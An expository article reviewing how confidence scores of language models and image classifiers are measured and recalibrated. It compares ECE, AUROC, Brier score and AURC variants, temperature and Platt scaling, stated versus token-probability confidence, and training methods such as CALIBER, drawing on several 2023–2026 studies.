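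An increasing map cannot calibrate every score. If B's two numbers were swapped, the less accurate group would have the higher confidence, and it would keep the higher confidence after any such map. The map could at best push both numbers towards the base accuracy of 70%. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) makes the general point that recalibration relies on accuracy already rising with confidence.

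### Repairing the scale

Li and colleagues used temperature scaling. It converts a confidence p to log-odds, divides by a constant T (the temperature), and converts back:

$$p'=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A temperature above 1 moves every confidence closer to 0.5. Each of the three steps is strictly increasing, so the ranking doesn't change. T was chosen to minimize log loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened) on 30% of the GSM8K problems and tested on the other 70%. LLaDA's ECE fell from 31.0% to 12.1%, while its AUROC stayed at 0.826. Qwen's ECE fell from 11.7% to 2.3%, so Qwen was still better calibrated after both models were scaled.

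Using each model's overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer would give a Brier score of 0.233 for LLaDA and 0.161 for Qwen. LLaDA's raw confidence scored worse than this baseline, at 0.299, but temperature scaling lowered its score to 0.212. Scaling lowered Qwen's score from 0.172 to 0.158, barely below its baseline. Qwen still has the lower Brier score, but nearly all of its lead comes from its higher accuracy.

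LLaDA's remaining 12% arises because temperature scaling cannot move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. Scaling divides the log-odds by a positive number, so positive log-odds stay positive. A confidence of 0.9 therefore stays above 0.5, however rarely such answers are right. Li and colleagues also sorted the answers by confidence and fitted a separate temperature to each fifth. The least confident fifth got a temperature of exactly 10, apparently the highest value their search allowed. That is expected if fewer than half of those answers were right. With separate temperatures, the ECE was 10.1%.

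Score B has the same problem. A single temperature of about 2.8 gives the lowest log loss and changes 0.99 to 0.835 and 0.90 to 0.685. Confidence is now too low for the better group and still far too high for the worse group, and ECE has only fallen from 0.254 to 0.213.

Platt scaling solves this with a second constant. It multiplies the log-odds by a and adds b:

$$p'=\sigma\!\left(a\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b\right)$$

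This map is strictly increasing whenever a is positive, and temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0. For score B, setting a = 1.53 and b = −4.10 gives the two groups confidences of 0.95 and 0.325, which are their actual accuracies. ECE drops to zero and the Brier score falls from 0.249 to 0.116. This follows from the decomposition of the Brier score, since the map removes the calibration error of 0.133 and leaves the resolution unchanged. After recalibration, score B equals score A on ECE and beats it on the other three metrics.

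The second constant can make a large difference with real models too. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) tested both methods on Llama-3.2-3B's stated confidence in its answers to factual questions from the PopQA dataset. ECE was 0.568 before recalibration, 0.302 with one temperature and 0.008 with Platt scaling. A second model, Qwen2.5-3B, had almost the same pattern on a different dataset. ECE would be 0.30 if every confidence ended up at 0.5 and 20% of the answers were right. The ECE of 0.008 doesn't show whether the scores still separated right answers from wrong ones. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) concludes from tests on code that there is usually no reason to restrict recalibration to one parameter.

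Li and colleagues also report that isotonic regression reduced ECE to zero for both models. They seem to have fitted and tested it on the same answers, which guarantees an ECE of zero because isotonic regression replaces each group's confidence with that group's accuracy.

### Where LLaDA ranks better

The comparison with Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K is among the most favourable to LLaDA. Li and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B, another autoregressive model, and four more datasets. These are the AUROCs:

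| Dataset | LLaDA-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.826 | 0.611 | 0.737 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 0.836 | 0.549 | 0.576 |
| GSM-Hard (harder version of GSM8K) | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.691 |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 0.680 | 0.560 | 0.790 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 0.533 | 0.850 | 0.839 |

LLaDA's lead on GSM8K shrinks from 0.215 to 0.089 when it is compared with Llama-3.1-8B, which clearly beats it on SVAMP. On TriviaQA the metrics agree, since LLaDA's confidence is almost useless for ranking and its ECE of 56.0% is much worse than Qwen's 30.3%.

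The difference in the models' accuracy also complicates the GSM8K result. LLaDA got about 490 problems wrong and Qwen about 270. Some of LLaDA's additional errors may be easy to detect, so the two AUROCs don't measure performance on quite the same task.

Li and colleagues suggest that LLaDA's confidence reflects whether a solution is internally consistent, which would help more in arithmetic than in trivia. They tested this on 500 pairs of sums that differed only in the result. LLaDA gave the correct results an average probability of 98.7% and the wrong ones 73.1%. But Qwen's gap was larger, 97.8% against 57.3%, so the test doesn't explain why LLaDA should rank better than Qwen. Li and colleagues don't make a causal claim.

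When Li and colleagues sampled five Qwen solutions per problem and used the level of agreement as confidence, Qwen's AUROC rose to 0.863, above LLaDA's. This took about six times as long as generating a single Qwen solution.

### Whether ranking should come first

If one constant can fix most of a score's scale but no similar correction can fix its ranking, it seems sensible to choose the score that ranks best and recalibrate it afterwards. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) make this argument in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*. They trained a linear classifier to predict, from the internal state of a 2-billion-parameter model, whether the model's answer was right. The classifier was worse calibrated than the model's stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.22 against 0.07, but it ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.57.

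Platt scaling then reduced the classifier's ECE to 0.006. Every method tested ended up at 0.020 or less, so calibration hardly distinguished them. The classifier's Brier score was 0.09, compared with 0.15 for stated confidence. When accepted answers had to be 95% accurate, the classifier could accept 62% of all answers and stated confidence could accept none. Nearly all of the answers came from a single reading-comprehension dataset, so the result demonstrates the principle clearly but on a narrow range of questions.

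The most obvious drawback of recalibration is that someone has to label answers as right or wrong, though not necessarily many of them. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, recalibrated the token probabilities of models that solve maths problems. With Llama-3.1-8B, 50 labelled answers reduced ECE substantially. Harder datasets needed fewer labels. Llama gets 82% of GSM8K right, so 50 random answers contain only about nine errors to show how overconfident it is. On GSM-Hard, where it gets 35% right, 50 answers contain more than thirty errors.

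Applying an increasing function to a finished score cannot improve its ranking, but adding a classifier or retraining the model can. This usually takes much more data than repairing calibration. Alves and Vermeersch trained their classifier on about 75,000 graded answers. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, fine-tuned the model itself. Over seven tasks, this raised the average AUROC of Qwen3-4B from 0.806 to 0.879 and cut its ECE from 0.163 to 0.034.

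The large calibration errors that remain after temperature scaling are evidence against using a single temperature on very inaccurate models, but only weak evidence against recalibration in general. With a single temperature, LLaDA still had an ECE of 42.5% on MATH-500, 33.2% on GSM-Hard and 38.9% on TriviaQA. On MATH-500 the model is right only 15.6% of the time and its scaled confidences cannot fall below 0.5, so its ECE must be at least 34%. On TriviaQA that minimum would be only about 7%, and the rest of the error probably comes from the temperature apparently being capped at 10. Platt scaling, another recalibration method, has neither problem.

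### Using a fitted map on other questions

A more serious difficulty is that the questions can change after the map is fitted. Ma and colleagues fitted maps with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and applied them unchanged to another dataset or to the other model. The table shows the change in ECE compared with no recalibration, so a positive number means the map increased the error.

| Fitted on | Applied to | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
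|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSM-Hard | −0.209 | −0.083 |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | Llama, GSM8K | +0.189 | +0.213 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM-Hard | −0.034 | −0.054 |
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | Qwen, GSM8K | +0.242 | −0.011 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | +0.458 | +0.658 |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | Qwen, GSM-Hard | −0.185 | −0.003 |
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | Llama, GSM-Hard | −0.527 | −0.318 |

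Maps fitted on the easier dataset always helped on GSM-Hard, because raw confidence there is so inflated that almost any reduction is an improvement. A map fitted on GSM-Hard, where accuracy is 35%, makes confidence much too low on the easier dataset, where accuracy is 82%.

The worst figure in the table, +0.658, comes from applying Qwen's fitted temperature of 3.90 to Llama on GSM8K. Llama's own fitted temperature was 1.82. Llama's ECE rose from 0.166 without recalibration to 0.824, which matches its 82.4% accuracy on GSM8K. ECE equals accuracy when confidence is close to zero for every answer. Confidence can fall that low because Ma and colleagues applied the temperature to the token logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities for its whole vocabulary. The higher temperature apparently spread Llama's probability over so many tokens that almost none was left for the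 answer.

Li and colleagues found milder effects when they rescaled the finished score instead. A temperature fitted to Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K reduced its ECE from 10.2% to 2.9% on SVAMP and from 41.9% to 31.6% on GSM-Hard. But a temperature fitted on the harder GSM8K problems raised ECE on the easier ones from 5.5% to 12.2%. LLaDA improved in both directions, though its ECE remained about 18%. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) states that a learned temperature generalizes poorly to other datasets, but the experiments support the more specific claim that transfer from easy to hard questions usually helps a model that is overconfident on both, while transfer from hard to easy often does harm.

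Rankings can also get worse on new questions. Alves and Vermeersch applied their classifier to six datasets not used in training, on which the language model's accuracy was 65% instead of 81%. The AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, accuracy among the accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%. Choosing a new threshold on the new answers restored 95% accuracy, but the classifier then accepted only 21% of them, compared with 62% before. The ranking held up better than the threshold, which supports putting ranking first. However, a good ranking on one task may not carry over to another. LLaDA's AUROC is 0.826 on school maths but 0.533 on trivia, and rescaling the scores afterwards cannot fix a poor ranking.

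### When temperature scaling changes the ranking

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the common description of temperature scaling as preserving the ranking of predictions. This ranking is among the possible answers to one question, so the most probable answer remains the most probable. AUROC compares confidence across different questions, and that order can change if the temperature acts on logits for many classes or tokens.

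Dividing logits by T is equivalent to raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Suppose that a model gives its answer to one question a probability of 0.88, with the remaining 0.12 on a single alternative. On another question, its answer has 0.90 and twenty alternatives have 0.005 each. With T = 2, every probability becomes its square root before rescaling:

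$$\frac{\sqrt{0.88}}{\sqrt{0.88}+\sqrt{0.12}}=0.73,\qquad \frac{\sqrt{0.90}}{\sqrt{0.90}+20\sqrt{0.005}}=0.40$$

The second answer had a higher probability than the first and now has a much lower one, because a high temperature raises the combined probability of many small alternatives more than the probability of one large alternative. This reversal cannot happen with only two possible answers, since the probability then depends on a single difference between logits. It can also happen in image classifiers with hundreds of classes.

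Averaging over tokens can also change the order of answers. An answer whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.999 and 0.58 has a mean of 0.79, just below an answer whose two tokens both have 0.80. If the log-odds of each token are first divided by a temperature of 2, the means become 0.75 and 0.67, and the order reverses. Li and colleagues avoided this by averaging first and rescaling only the average. Their version with five temperatures can still change the order, because scores can cross where one group ends and the next begins. Over five random splits of the data, it left LLaDA's AUROC unchanged but lowered Qwen's by 0.016 on average.

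The effect can be much larger when the temperature also controls how the model generates its answers. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, fitted one temperature to the token logits, using about 60,000 examples from each dataset. They then sampled ten answers per question, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated confidence in seven ways, the simplest being the share of samples in the largest group. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, temperature scaling greatly improved the ranking given by this share but made its calibration slightly worse. Its AUROC was 0.534 at a temperature of 1, 0.618 at 0.5 and 0.726 at the fitted temperature. Its calibration error at those temperatures, measured with bins of equal size, was 0.051, 0.050 and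 0.058.

The ranking does not always improve. For Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, one of the seven measures had an AUROC of 0.739 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.709 at the fitted temperature. Changing the temperature also produces new samples, which can change both the answer the system gives and whether it is right, so the comparison is not between two scores for the same answers.

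For Qwen on Natural Questions, the calibration error of the simple share was 0.319 at temperature 0.5 and 0.487 at temperature 1. The error should have been higher at 0.5, because lower temperatures make samples more alike, which increases agreement among them and therefore overconfidence. Unless accuracy dropped sharply at temperature 1, something besides temperature probably differed between the two settings, and it may also explain some of the gain in AUROC.

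## Stated confidence against token probability on the same answers

The prompt placed before an answer when computing its token probabilities can determine whether those probabilities rank a model's answers better or worse than its stated confidence does. Kim and Kang kept the answers fixed and changed only that prompt, which reversed the AUROC comparison in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset and the ECE comparison in 8. Both signals scored the same answers, so neither could gain from a higher base accuracy, but accuracy still affects which signal has the lower ECE.

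### The same answer in three contexts

Kim and Kang tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. The questions came from TriviaQA, SciQ (school science), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and four subjects of the exam collection MMLU. Each model wrote a short answer after "Guess:" and its confidence after "Probability:". An answer counted as right if it matched a reference answer or if one contained the other.

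The researchers then fed each answer back to the model that wrote it and computed the geometric mean of its token probabilities in three contexts:

- In the bare context, the prompt is the question followed by "Answer:", and the model's reply begins with the answer itself.
- In the Answer slot, the prompt is the question, and the reply begins with "Answer:".
- In the Guess slot, the prompt is the one that asks for a guess and a probability, and the reply begins with "Guess:". The model originally wrote its answer here.

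The answers, their marks and the stated confidence are the same in all three, so only the token score can change. These are averages over the 20 settings:

| Context | Mean token probability | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| Answer slot | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.702 |
| Guess slot | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence has a higher AUROC than token probability by 0.134 in the bare context, but a lower one by 0.055 in the Guess slot. Average AURC is also better for stated confidence in the bare context and for token probability in the Guess slot. Average ECE is better for token probability in both contexts, so it disagrees with the two ranking metrics only in the bare context.

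Moving from the bare context to the Guess slot changed the ECE gap between stated confidence and token probability by 0.287 on average and the AUROC gap by 0.189. Token AUROC rose in all 20 settings. The 95% intervals for the gap excluded zero in both contexts for all 8 ECE reversals and for 8 of the 13 AUROC reversals; the other five are less certain. An earlier version of the study, with three models and 12 settings, also reported reversals for AURC and found only 3, compared with 9 for AUROC.

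Kim and Kang do not count the settings in which one signal has the better ECE and the other the better AUROC within the same context, but their other counts give a minimum. Across the three contexts, the signal with the better AUROC changed in 14 settings, and the signal with the better ECE changed in 8. So in at least six settings the better signal changed on AUROC but not on ECE, and the two metrics must have disagreed in at least one context. Three of the 13 AUROC reversals between the bare context and the Guess slot were on TruthfulQA, where ECE had none.

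The pattern was different when the models answered SciQ and MMLU as multiple-choice questions. The better-scoring confidence measure changed in five of these ten settings under ECE and in none under AUROC, so the two metrics must again have disagreed in at least five. Only one of the five ECE reversals exceeded statistical uncertainty. The context also had much less effect on four of the five models, probably because even the plain multiple-choice prompt included an instruction to reply with a single letter.

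The effect persisted in larger models. With Qwen2.5-72B, the AUROC gap moved by 0.288 on average, more than in the main experiment. With base models, which have not been tuned to follow instructions, the direction was inconsistent, and token AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 settings. The study also dropped many base-model answers because they did not follow the requested format. It did not test closed models, long answers or models that reason before answering.

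### Why ECE can favour the worse ranking

A chat model may be likely to answer a bare question with a full sentence, which gives a short answer a low token probability even if the model's confidence in it is high. The average token probability of 0.149 in the bare context is therefore far below accuracy in most settings. Stated confidence is too high, averaging 0.913 for right answers, 0.813 for wrong ones, and about 0.86 overall.

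ECE compares each of these levels with accuracy. If token probability is too low in every bin and stated confidence too high, then at accuracy *a*

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{token}}\approx a-0.15,\qquad \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{stated}}\approx 0.86-a$$

Stated confidence and token probability have equal ECE when accuracy is about 50%. Token probability has the lower ECE when accuracy is below that, and stated confidence has the lower ECE when it is above, regardless of which ranks the answers better.

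Stricter marking shows the same effect with real answers. Kim and Kang re-marked the answers, requiring an exact match, and left out TruthfulQA because hardly any of its answers passed. Accuracy fell from 49.3% to 38.7%. By the formulas, this should move the ECE gap in the bare context by twice 10.6 points, or 0.212, in favour of token probability. The actual change was 0.181. In three SciQ settings, stated confidence had the lower ECE before the re-marking and token probability had the lower ECE afterwards, although the answers and both sets of scores were the same. In the Guess slot, both signals are above accuracy, so stricter marking raises both errors about equally, and the gap moved by only 0.005.

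Stated confidence can also have the lower ECE when token probability ranks answers better, just as score A had a lower ECE than score B in the 100-answer example. This is most likely when accuracy is high, because stated confidence clusters on a few high values, which are then close to the actual accuracy. At 85% accuracy, stated confidence with a mean of 0.86 could be almost perfectly calibrated, whereas a token score with the Guess slot's mean of 0.732 would have an ECE of at least 0.118.

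### What the prompt changes

AUROC depends only on ranking, and it differs between the two contexts, so they rank the answers differently. To find out which words in the prompt mattered, Kim and Kang changed the Answer slot into the Guess slot one edit at a time and scored the same answers after each edit.

| Edit, in order | Change in token AUROC | Average change in ECE gap, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|
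| Replace "Answer:" with "Guess:" | +0.062 | 0.070 |
| Ask for a short answer and nothing else | +0.109 | 0.181 |
| Add the rest of the output format | +0.040 | 0.053 |
| Ask for a probability | −0.002 | 0.060 |

The instruction to answer briefly had the largest effect on both metrics. It presumably makes a low probability more informative, since the model can no longer start a sentence instead. The request for a probability left the ranking almost unchanged but raised the average token score from 0.663 to 0.732, which changed the ECE comparison. The effect sizes depend on the order of the edits. When the "Guess:" edit came last instead of first, the request for a probability lowered AUROC by 0.033.

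The Guess slot has an advantage over the bare context because the model chose its answer there. Kim and Kang therefore repeated the comparison with answers from a prompt that asked only for a short answer. The AUROC of token probability was 0.775 in the prompt that produced these answers, 0.730 in the Guess slot and 0.573 in the bare context. Stated confidence, which the models gave after receiving the answer, had an AUROC of 0.708. Token probability in the Guess slot still ranked the answers better than stated confidence did, even though the answers came from a different prompt.

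The two contexts still differ after recalibration. After isotonic regression within each context, the Brier score was 0.196 in the bare context and 0.170 in the Guess slot, because the Guess slot's ranking is more informative. Applying the map fitted in one context to the other raised the Brier score in every setting, on average by 0.124 when the Guess slot's map was applied to the bare context and by 0.149 in the other direction. Anyone setting a threshold or fitting a map therefore needs to use the finished system's prompt.

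A more serious error is scoring the reference answer instead of the model's own. In the Guess slot, this raised token AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783. The reference string had an average probability of 0.460 when the model was right and 0.105 when it was wrong, partly because a right answer is often the reference string itself. No deployed system could use this score, because it requires knowing the correct answer.

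### What stated confidence responds to

Kim and Kang also gave the models answers to rate. When a model rated both the correct answer and another model's wrong answer to the same question, it gave the correct one more confidence in 32% of pairs, less in 22% and the same in 46%. If ties count as half, the success rate is 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. The AUROC of 0.702 for the models' own answers compares answers to different questions, so much of it may come from telling easy questions from hard ones. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a wrong answer from another model was available mainly for harder questions.

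Wording affected confidence more than correctness did. On TriviaQA, the standard form of a correct answer received 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative form listed in the dataset, twice the average difference of 0.056 between right and wrong answers. With the alternative form, the correct answer received slightly less confidence than the wrong one.

### Earlier comparisons

In 2023, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues reported in *Just ask for calibration* that the stated confidence of models tuned with human feedback was often better calibrated than the models' probabilities. In 2024, Ni, Bi and colleagues found that probabilities did better than stated confidence on less common questions. The same year, Xiong, Hu and colleagues found that agreement among five sampled answers consistently outperformed stated confidence.

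These findings need not contradict each other, because the probabilities came from different procedures. As Kim and Kang point out, token probabilities were not available for the closed models in the 2023 study, so Tian and colleagues estimated them from ten sampled answers to a prompt that did not ask for confidence. Ni and colleagues used token probabilities under a prompt that also asked the model whether it was certain. In Kim and Kang's experiment, stated confidence ranks answers better than probabilities from the first kind of prompt do, but worse than those from the second. This fits the earlier results, but those studies also used other models and metrics.

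Kim and Kang reviewed twelve published comparisons, which contained fifteen probability-based methods. Of the eleven methods whose context the papers specified, six used a prompt that did not ask for confidence and five used one that did. None of the papers compared the two contexts on the same answer. The new study does not show that the earlier conclusions were wrong, but anyone claiming that one signal is better now needs to specify the context. The choice of ECE formula matters far less than the context, since three alternatives to the ten-bin version changed the average gap by at most 0.027.

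### Training a model to state its confidence

Training can change a model's stated confidence directly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model answers each question several times, and a program rewards the right answers. Finlay and colleagues compared several ways of adding a reward based on confidence. Each uses a squared error, as the Brier score does, but they differ in the value that confidence is compared with.

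One target is the outcome *c* of the individual answer, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If *q* is the probability that the answer is right, given everything the model can see, a stated confidence *p* has an expected loss of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p-c)^2\right]=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest when *p* equals *q*, the true probability. Another target is the share of the model's attempts at the question that are right. This rewards the model for recognizing which questions it can solve, but not for rating a right attempt above a wrong attempt at the same question, because both have the same target.

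CALIBER, the method Finlay and colleagues propose, trains a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning. The first confidence is trained to match the model's success rate over all attempts, since no answer exists yet, and the second to match whether the answer given is correct. Training also rewards correct answers and following the format. The evaluation uses the second confidence. Methods with names ending in "-lite" are simplified versions of other groups' methods that Finlay and colleagues trained themselves, so the figures may not reflect the originals. The results are for two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on BigMathDigits, a set of maths problems with numerical answers.

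| Method | Target for confidence | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 0.208 | 0.644 | 0.137 | 0.609 |
| RLVR | none | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| RLCR | outcome, after answering | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| COREA-lite | success rate, after answering | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| CoCA-lite | success rate, before reasoning | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
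| DCPO-lite | average of both, after answering | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| CALIBER | success rate before, outcome after | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

RLVR, which rewarded only right answers, made the 7B model's stated confidence useless for ranking its answers. After this training, the model's accuracy was 78.9% and its ECE was 0.211, exactly the error it would have if it always stated 100% confidence.

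CoCA-lite shows the opposite extreme at 30B, with an ECE of 0.023, almost as good as CALIBER's, but an AUROC close to 0.5. Finlay and colleagues suspect its confidence is nearly constant, and the Brier score supports this. At 82.8% accuracy, a constant confidence of 0.828 would give a Brier score of 0.142, and CoCA-lite's was 0.143. A likely cause is that all attempts at a question share one target, so their confidence rewards hardly differ and the training signal is weak. When Finlay and colleagues trained everything together from the start, pre-reasoning confidence collapsed to a handful of values. CALIBER avoids this by training only that confidence for the first 100 or 400 steps.

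The researchers also tested three datasets not used in training: TriviaQA, SimpleQA (short factual questions that the models nearly always got wrong) and GPQA (difficult science questions). Six trained methods, two model sizes and four datasets give 48 comparisons with the starting model. ECE and AUROC both improved or both got worse in 39 of them. In eight, ECE improved while AUROC got worse, and seven of these involve CoCA-lite. The eighth is RLCR on GPQA at 30B, where ECE fell from 0.248 to 0.130 and AUROC from 0.626 to 0.618.

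RLVR improved ranking but worsened calibration only once, on SimpleQA, where it raised the 7B model's AUROC from 0.592 to 0.627 and its ECE from 0.720 to 0.789. Only about 5% of the answers were right, so ECE there mostly measures how high the model's confidence is.

CALIBER also improved ECE with almost no gain in ranking. On GPQA, the 7B model's ECE fell from 0.419 to 0.093, while its AUROC went from 0.584 to 0.585. The model had learned to state lower numbers on hard questions but was barely better at telling its wrong answers from its right ones.

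Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets to test whether matching each target to its position matters. On the three new datasets, CALIBER had a lower ECE than the swapped version in all six comparisons but a higher AUROC in only four. For the 30B model on GPQA, CALIBER's ECE was 0.025 and the swapped version's was 0.143, while their AUROCs were 0.731 and 0.725. So most of the benefit there is in the scale of the confidence, which recalibration could also correct given labelled GPQA answers. COREA-lite, whose target ignores the individual answer, had the highest AUROC on TriviaQA at both sizes, so recognizing hard questions seems to account for much of the ranking there too.

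The small differences on BigMathDigits deserve little weight because Finlay and colleagues used its evaluation questions to choose the best of several checkpoints for each method, then reported results on the same questions. They did not use the other datasets to choose checkpoints.

Xie and colleagues found a similar divergence in token-based confidence when they trained Qwen3-4B on seven tasks. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label or, for open questions, the probability of "Yes" when the model judged its own answer. Supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the correct label, improved both ECE and AUROC. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, improved average ECE from 0.163 to 0.117 but worsened AUROC from 0.806 to 0.785. On GSM8K, DPO lowered ECE from 0.069 to 0.047 and AUROC from 0.773 to 0.629.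 With GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, average ECE fell to 0.135 and AUROC hardly changed, at 0.809.

Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE after DPO and GRPO to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy when a model is overconfident. That could explain most of GRPO's average improvement, since accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8. It cannot explain DPO's result on TriviaQA, where ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.172 although accuracy also fell, from 54.2% to 53.3%. Xie and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning causes overconfidence, but this experiment is weak evidence for that. Qwen3-4B had already been through such training, and a further round made neither average worse.

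## How base accuracy distorts the area under the risk-coverage curve

A model can have a better AURC than another just because it makes fewer mistakes, even if its confidence is much worse at identifying them. The standard example comes from the 523 image classifiers that Galil and colleagues compared. EfficientNet-V2-XL is more accurate than ViT-B/32-SAM and has a lower AURC. Yet its accuracy does not exceed 95% at any confidence threshold, whereas ViT-B/32-SAM exceeds 95% at every coverage below 50%. Both are older image models, so the example is not evidence about current language models, but it did prompt one of the corrected metrics that language model studies now report.

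### Risk-coverage curves that cross

Both models sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes and use the probability of the chosen class as their confidence score. Cattelan and Silva (2023) tested them again among 84 classifiers in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*. EfficientNet-V2-XL classified 85.6% of the test images correctly and ViT-B/32-SAM 73.7%, so their error rates at full coverage were about 14% and 26%.

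ViT-B/32-SAM's error rate drops to 5% at about half coverage and to 2% at 36% coverage. EfficientNet-V2-XL's error rate never gets below 5%. At low coverage it rises as the threshold gets stricter, so errors are more common among its most confident answers than among slightly less confident ones.

The two curves therefore cross somewhere above 50% coverage. EfficientNet-V2-XL is the better choice for a system that must label nearly every image, and ViT-B/32-SAM is better for one that can pass half of them to a person. AURC averages the error rate over every coverage, so it ranks the models the same way for both systems. The AURC of EfficientNet-V2-XL is 0.070. For ViT-B/32-SAM it is about 0.076, calculated from the other figures that Cattelan and Silva give.

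Galil and colleagues argue that two risk-coverage curves are generally comparable only if one lies below the other throughout. If a system will only operate within a known range of coverage, they suggest averaging the error rate over that range alone.

### How accuracy limits AURC

Let r be the error rate at full coverage. If the confidence scores are random, the answers above any threshold are a random sample, so selective risk is r at every coverage and AURC is r.

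A perfect ranking puts all the right answers first. Selective risk is then zero until coverage reaches 1 − r, when the right answers run out. At any higher coverage c, the right answers still make up only 1 − r of all questions, so the error rate among the answers given is 1 − (1 − r)/c. The area is

$$\mathrm{AURC}^{*}=\int_{1-r}^{1}\left(1-\frac{1-r}{c}\right)dc=r+(1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

Both limits depend on nothing but accuracy:

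| Base accuracy | AURC, perfect ranking | AURC, random ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.049 |
| 90% | 0.005 | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| 80% | 0.021 | 0.200 | 0.179 |
| 70% | 0.050 | 0.300 | 0.250 |
| 60% | 0.094 | 0.400 | 0.306 |
| 40% | 0.233 | 0.600 | 0.367 |
| 20% | 0.478 | 0.800 | 0.322 |
| 5% | 0.800 | 0.950 | 0.150 |

A model with 60% accuracy whose confidence scores rank every correct answer above every wrong one has an area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) of 0.094. That is almost the same as the 0.100 for a model with 90% accuracy whose confidence scores are unrelated to correctness. Cattelan and Silva make this point with an AURC of 0.05, which could come from a useless confidence score or an ideal one. According to the table, the useless score would belong to a model with 95% accuracy and the ideal one to a model with 70%.

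The two stock-market models that Galil and colleagues imagine are a more extreme case. Their curves cross at 42% coverage. Below that, the 40%-accurate model with the perfect ranking makes fewer errors than the 95%-accurate model with the uninformative score, but AURC prefers the latter by 0.05 to 0.233. (Galil and colleagues print 0.12 instead of 0.233, which does not fit the formula but leaves the order the same.)

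### Subtracting the best possible area

Geifman and colleagues saw this problem when they proposed AURC, and they offered the excess area, E-AURC, as a remedy. It subtracts the part of the area that no confidence score could avoid:

$$\text{E-AURC}=\mathrm{AURC}-\mathrm{AURC}^{*}$$

A perfect ranking now scores zero at any accuracy. In the stock-market example, the 40%-accurate model scores 0 and the 95%-accurate one 0.049, so the order reverses. It also reverses for the image classifiers. EfficientNet-V2-XL has an unavoidable area of 0.011, which leaves an excess of 0.059. For ViT-B/32-SAM, the unavoidable area and the excess are both 0.038.

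However, E-AURC fixes only one end of the scale. For a random ranking, it is

$$r-\mathrm{AURC}^{*}=-(1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

which is the last column of the table. An uninformative score gets 0.095 at 90% accuracy and 0.306 at 60%, although it is equally useless in both cases. Galil and colleagues demonstrate this with two models that give every answer the same confidence. The one with 80% accuracy has an E-AURC of about 0.18 and the one with 20% accuracy about 0.32.

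The bias can also favour the less accurate model. The expression is largest at an accuracy of 1/e, or 37%, and shrinks below that. On questions as hard as SimpleQA, where the models that Finlay and colleagues trained got only about 5% right, a useless score has an E-AURC of 0.15, which looks better than the E-AURC of a useless score at 80% accuracy.

### Rescaling the area

Cattelan and Silva fixed the other end by dividing by the random ranking's excess:

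$$\mathrm{NAURC}=\frac{\mathrm{AURC}-\mathrm{AURC}^{*}}{r-\mathrm{AURC}^{*}}$$

The normalised area, NAURC, is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one at any accuracy, and it goes above 1 if the ranking is worse than random. For the 100-answer example, r is 0.30, the perfect area is 0.050 and the difference between random and perfect is 0.250. In a large population with the same proportions, the AURCs of scores A and B are 0.223 and 0.108, so

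$$\mathrm{NAURC}_A=\frac{0.223-0.050}{0.250}=0.69,\qquad \mathrm{NAURC}_B=\frac{0.108-0.050}{0.250}=0.23$$

Score A removes about 31% of the avoidable area and score B about 77%.

Normalisation cannot change the order of A and B, because both are scores for the same answers. With r fixed, E-AURC and NAURC increase with AURC, so all three metrics rank A and B the same way. The rankings can differ when the answers differ, as they do between two models or two prompts. They can also differ when each metric is averaged over several datasets, because the metrics weight the datasets differently.

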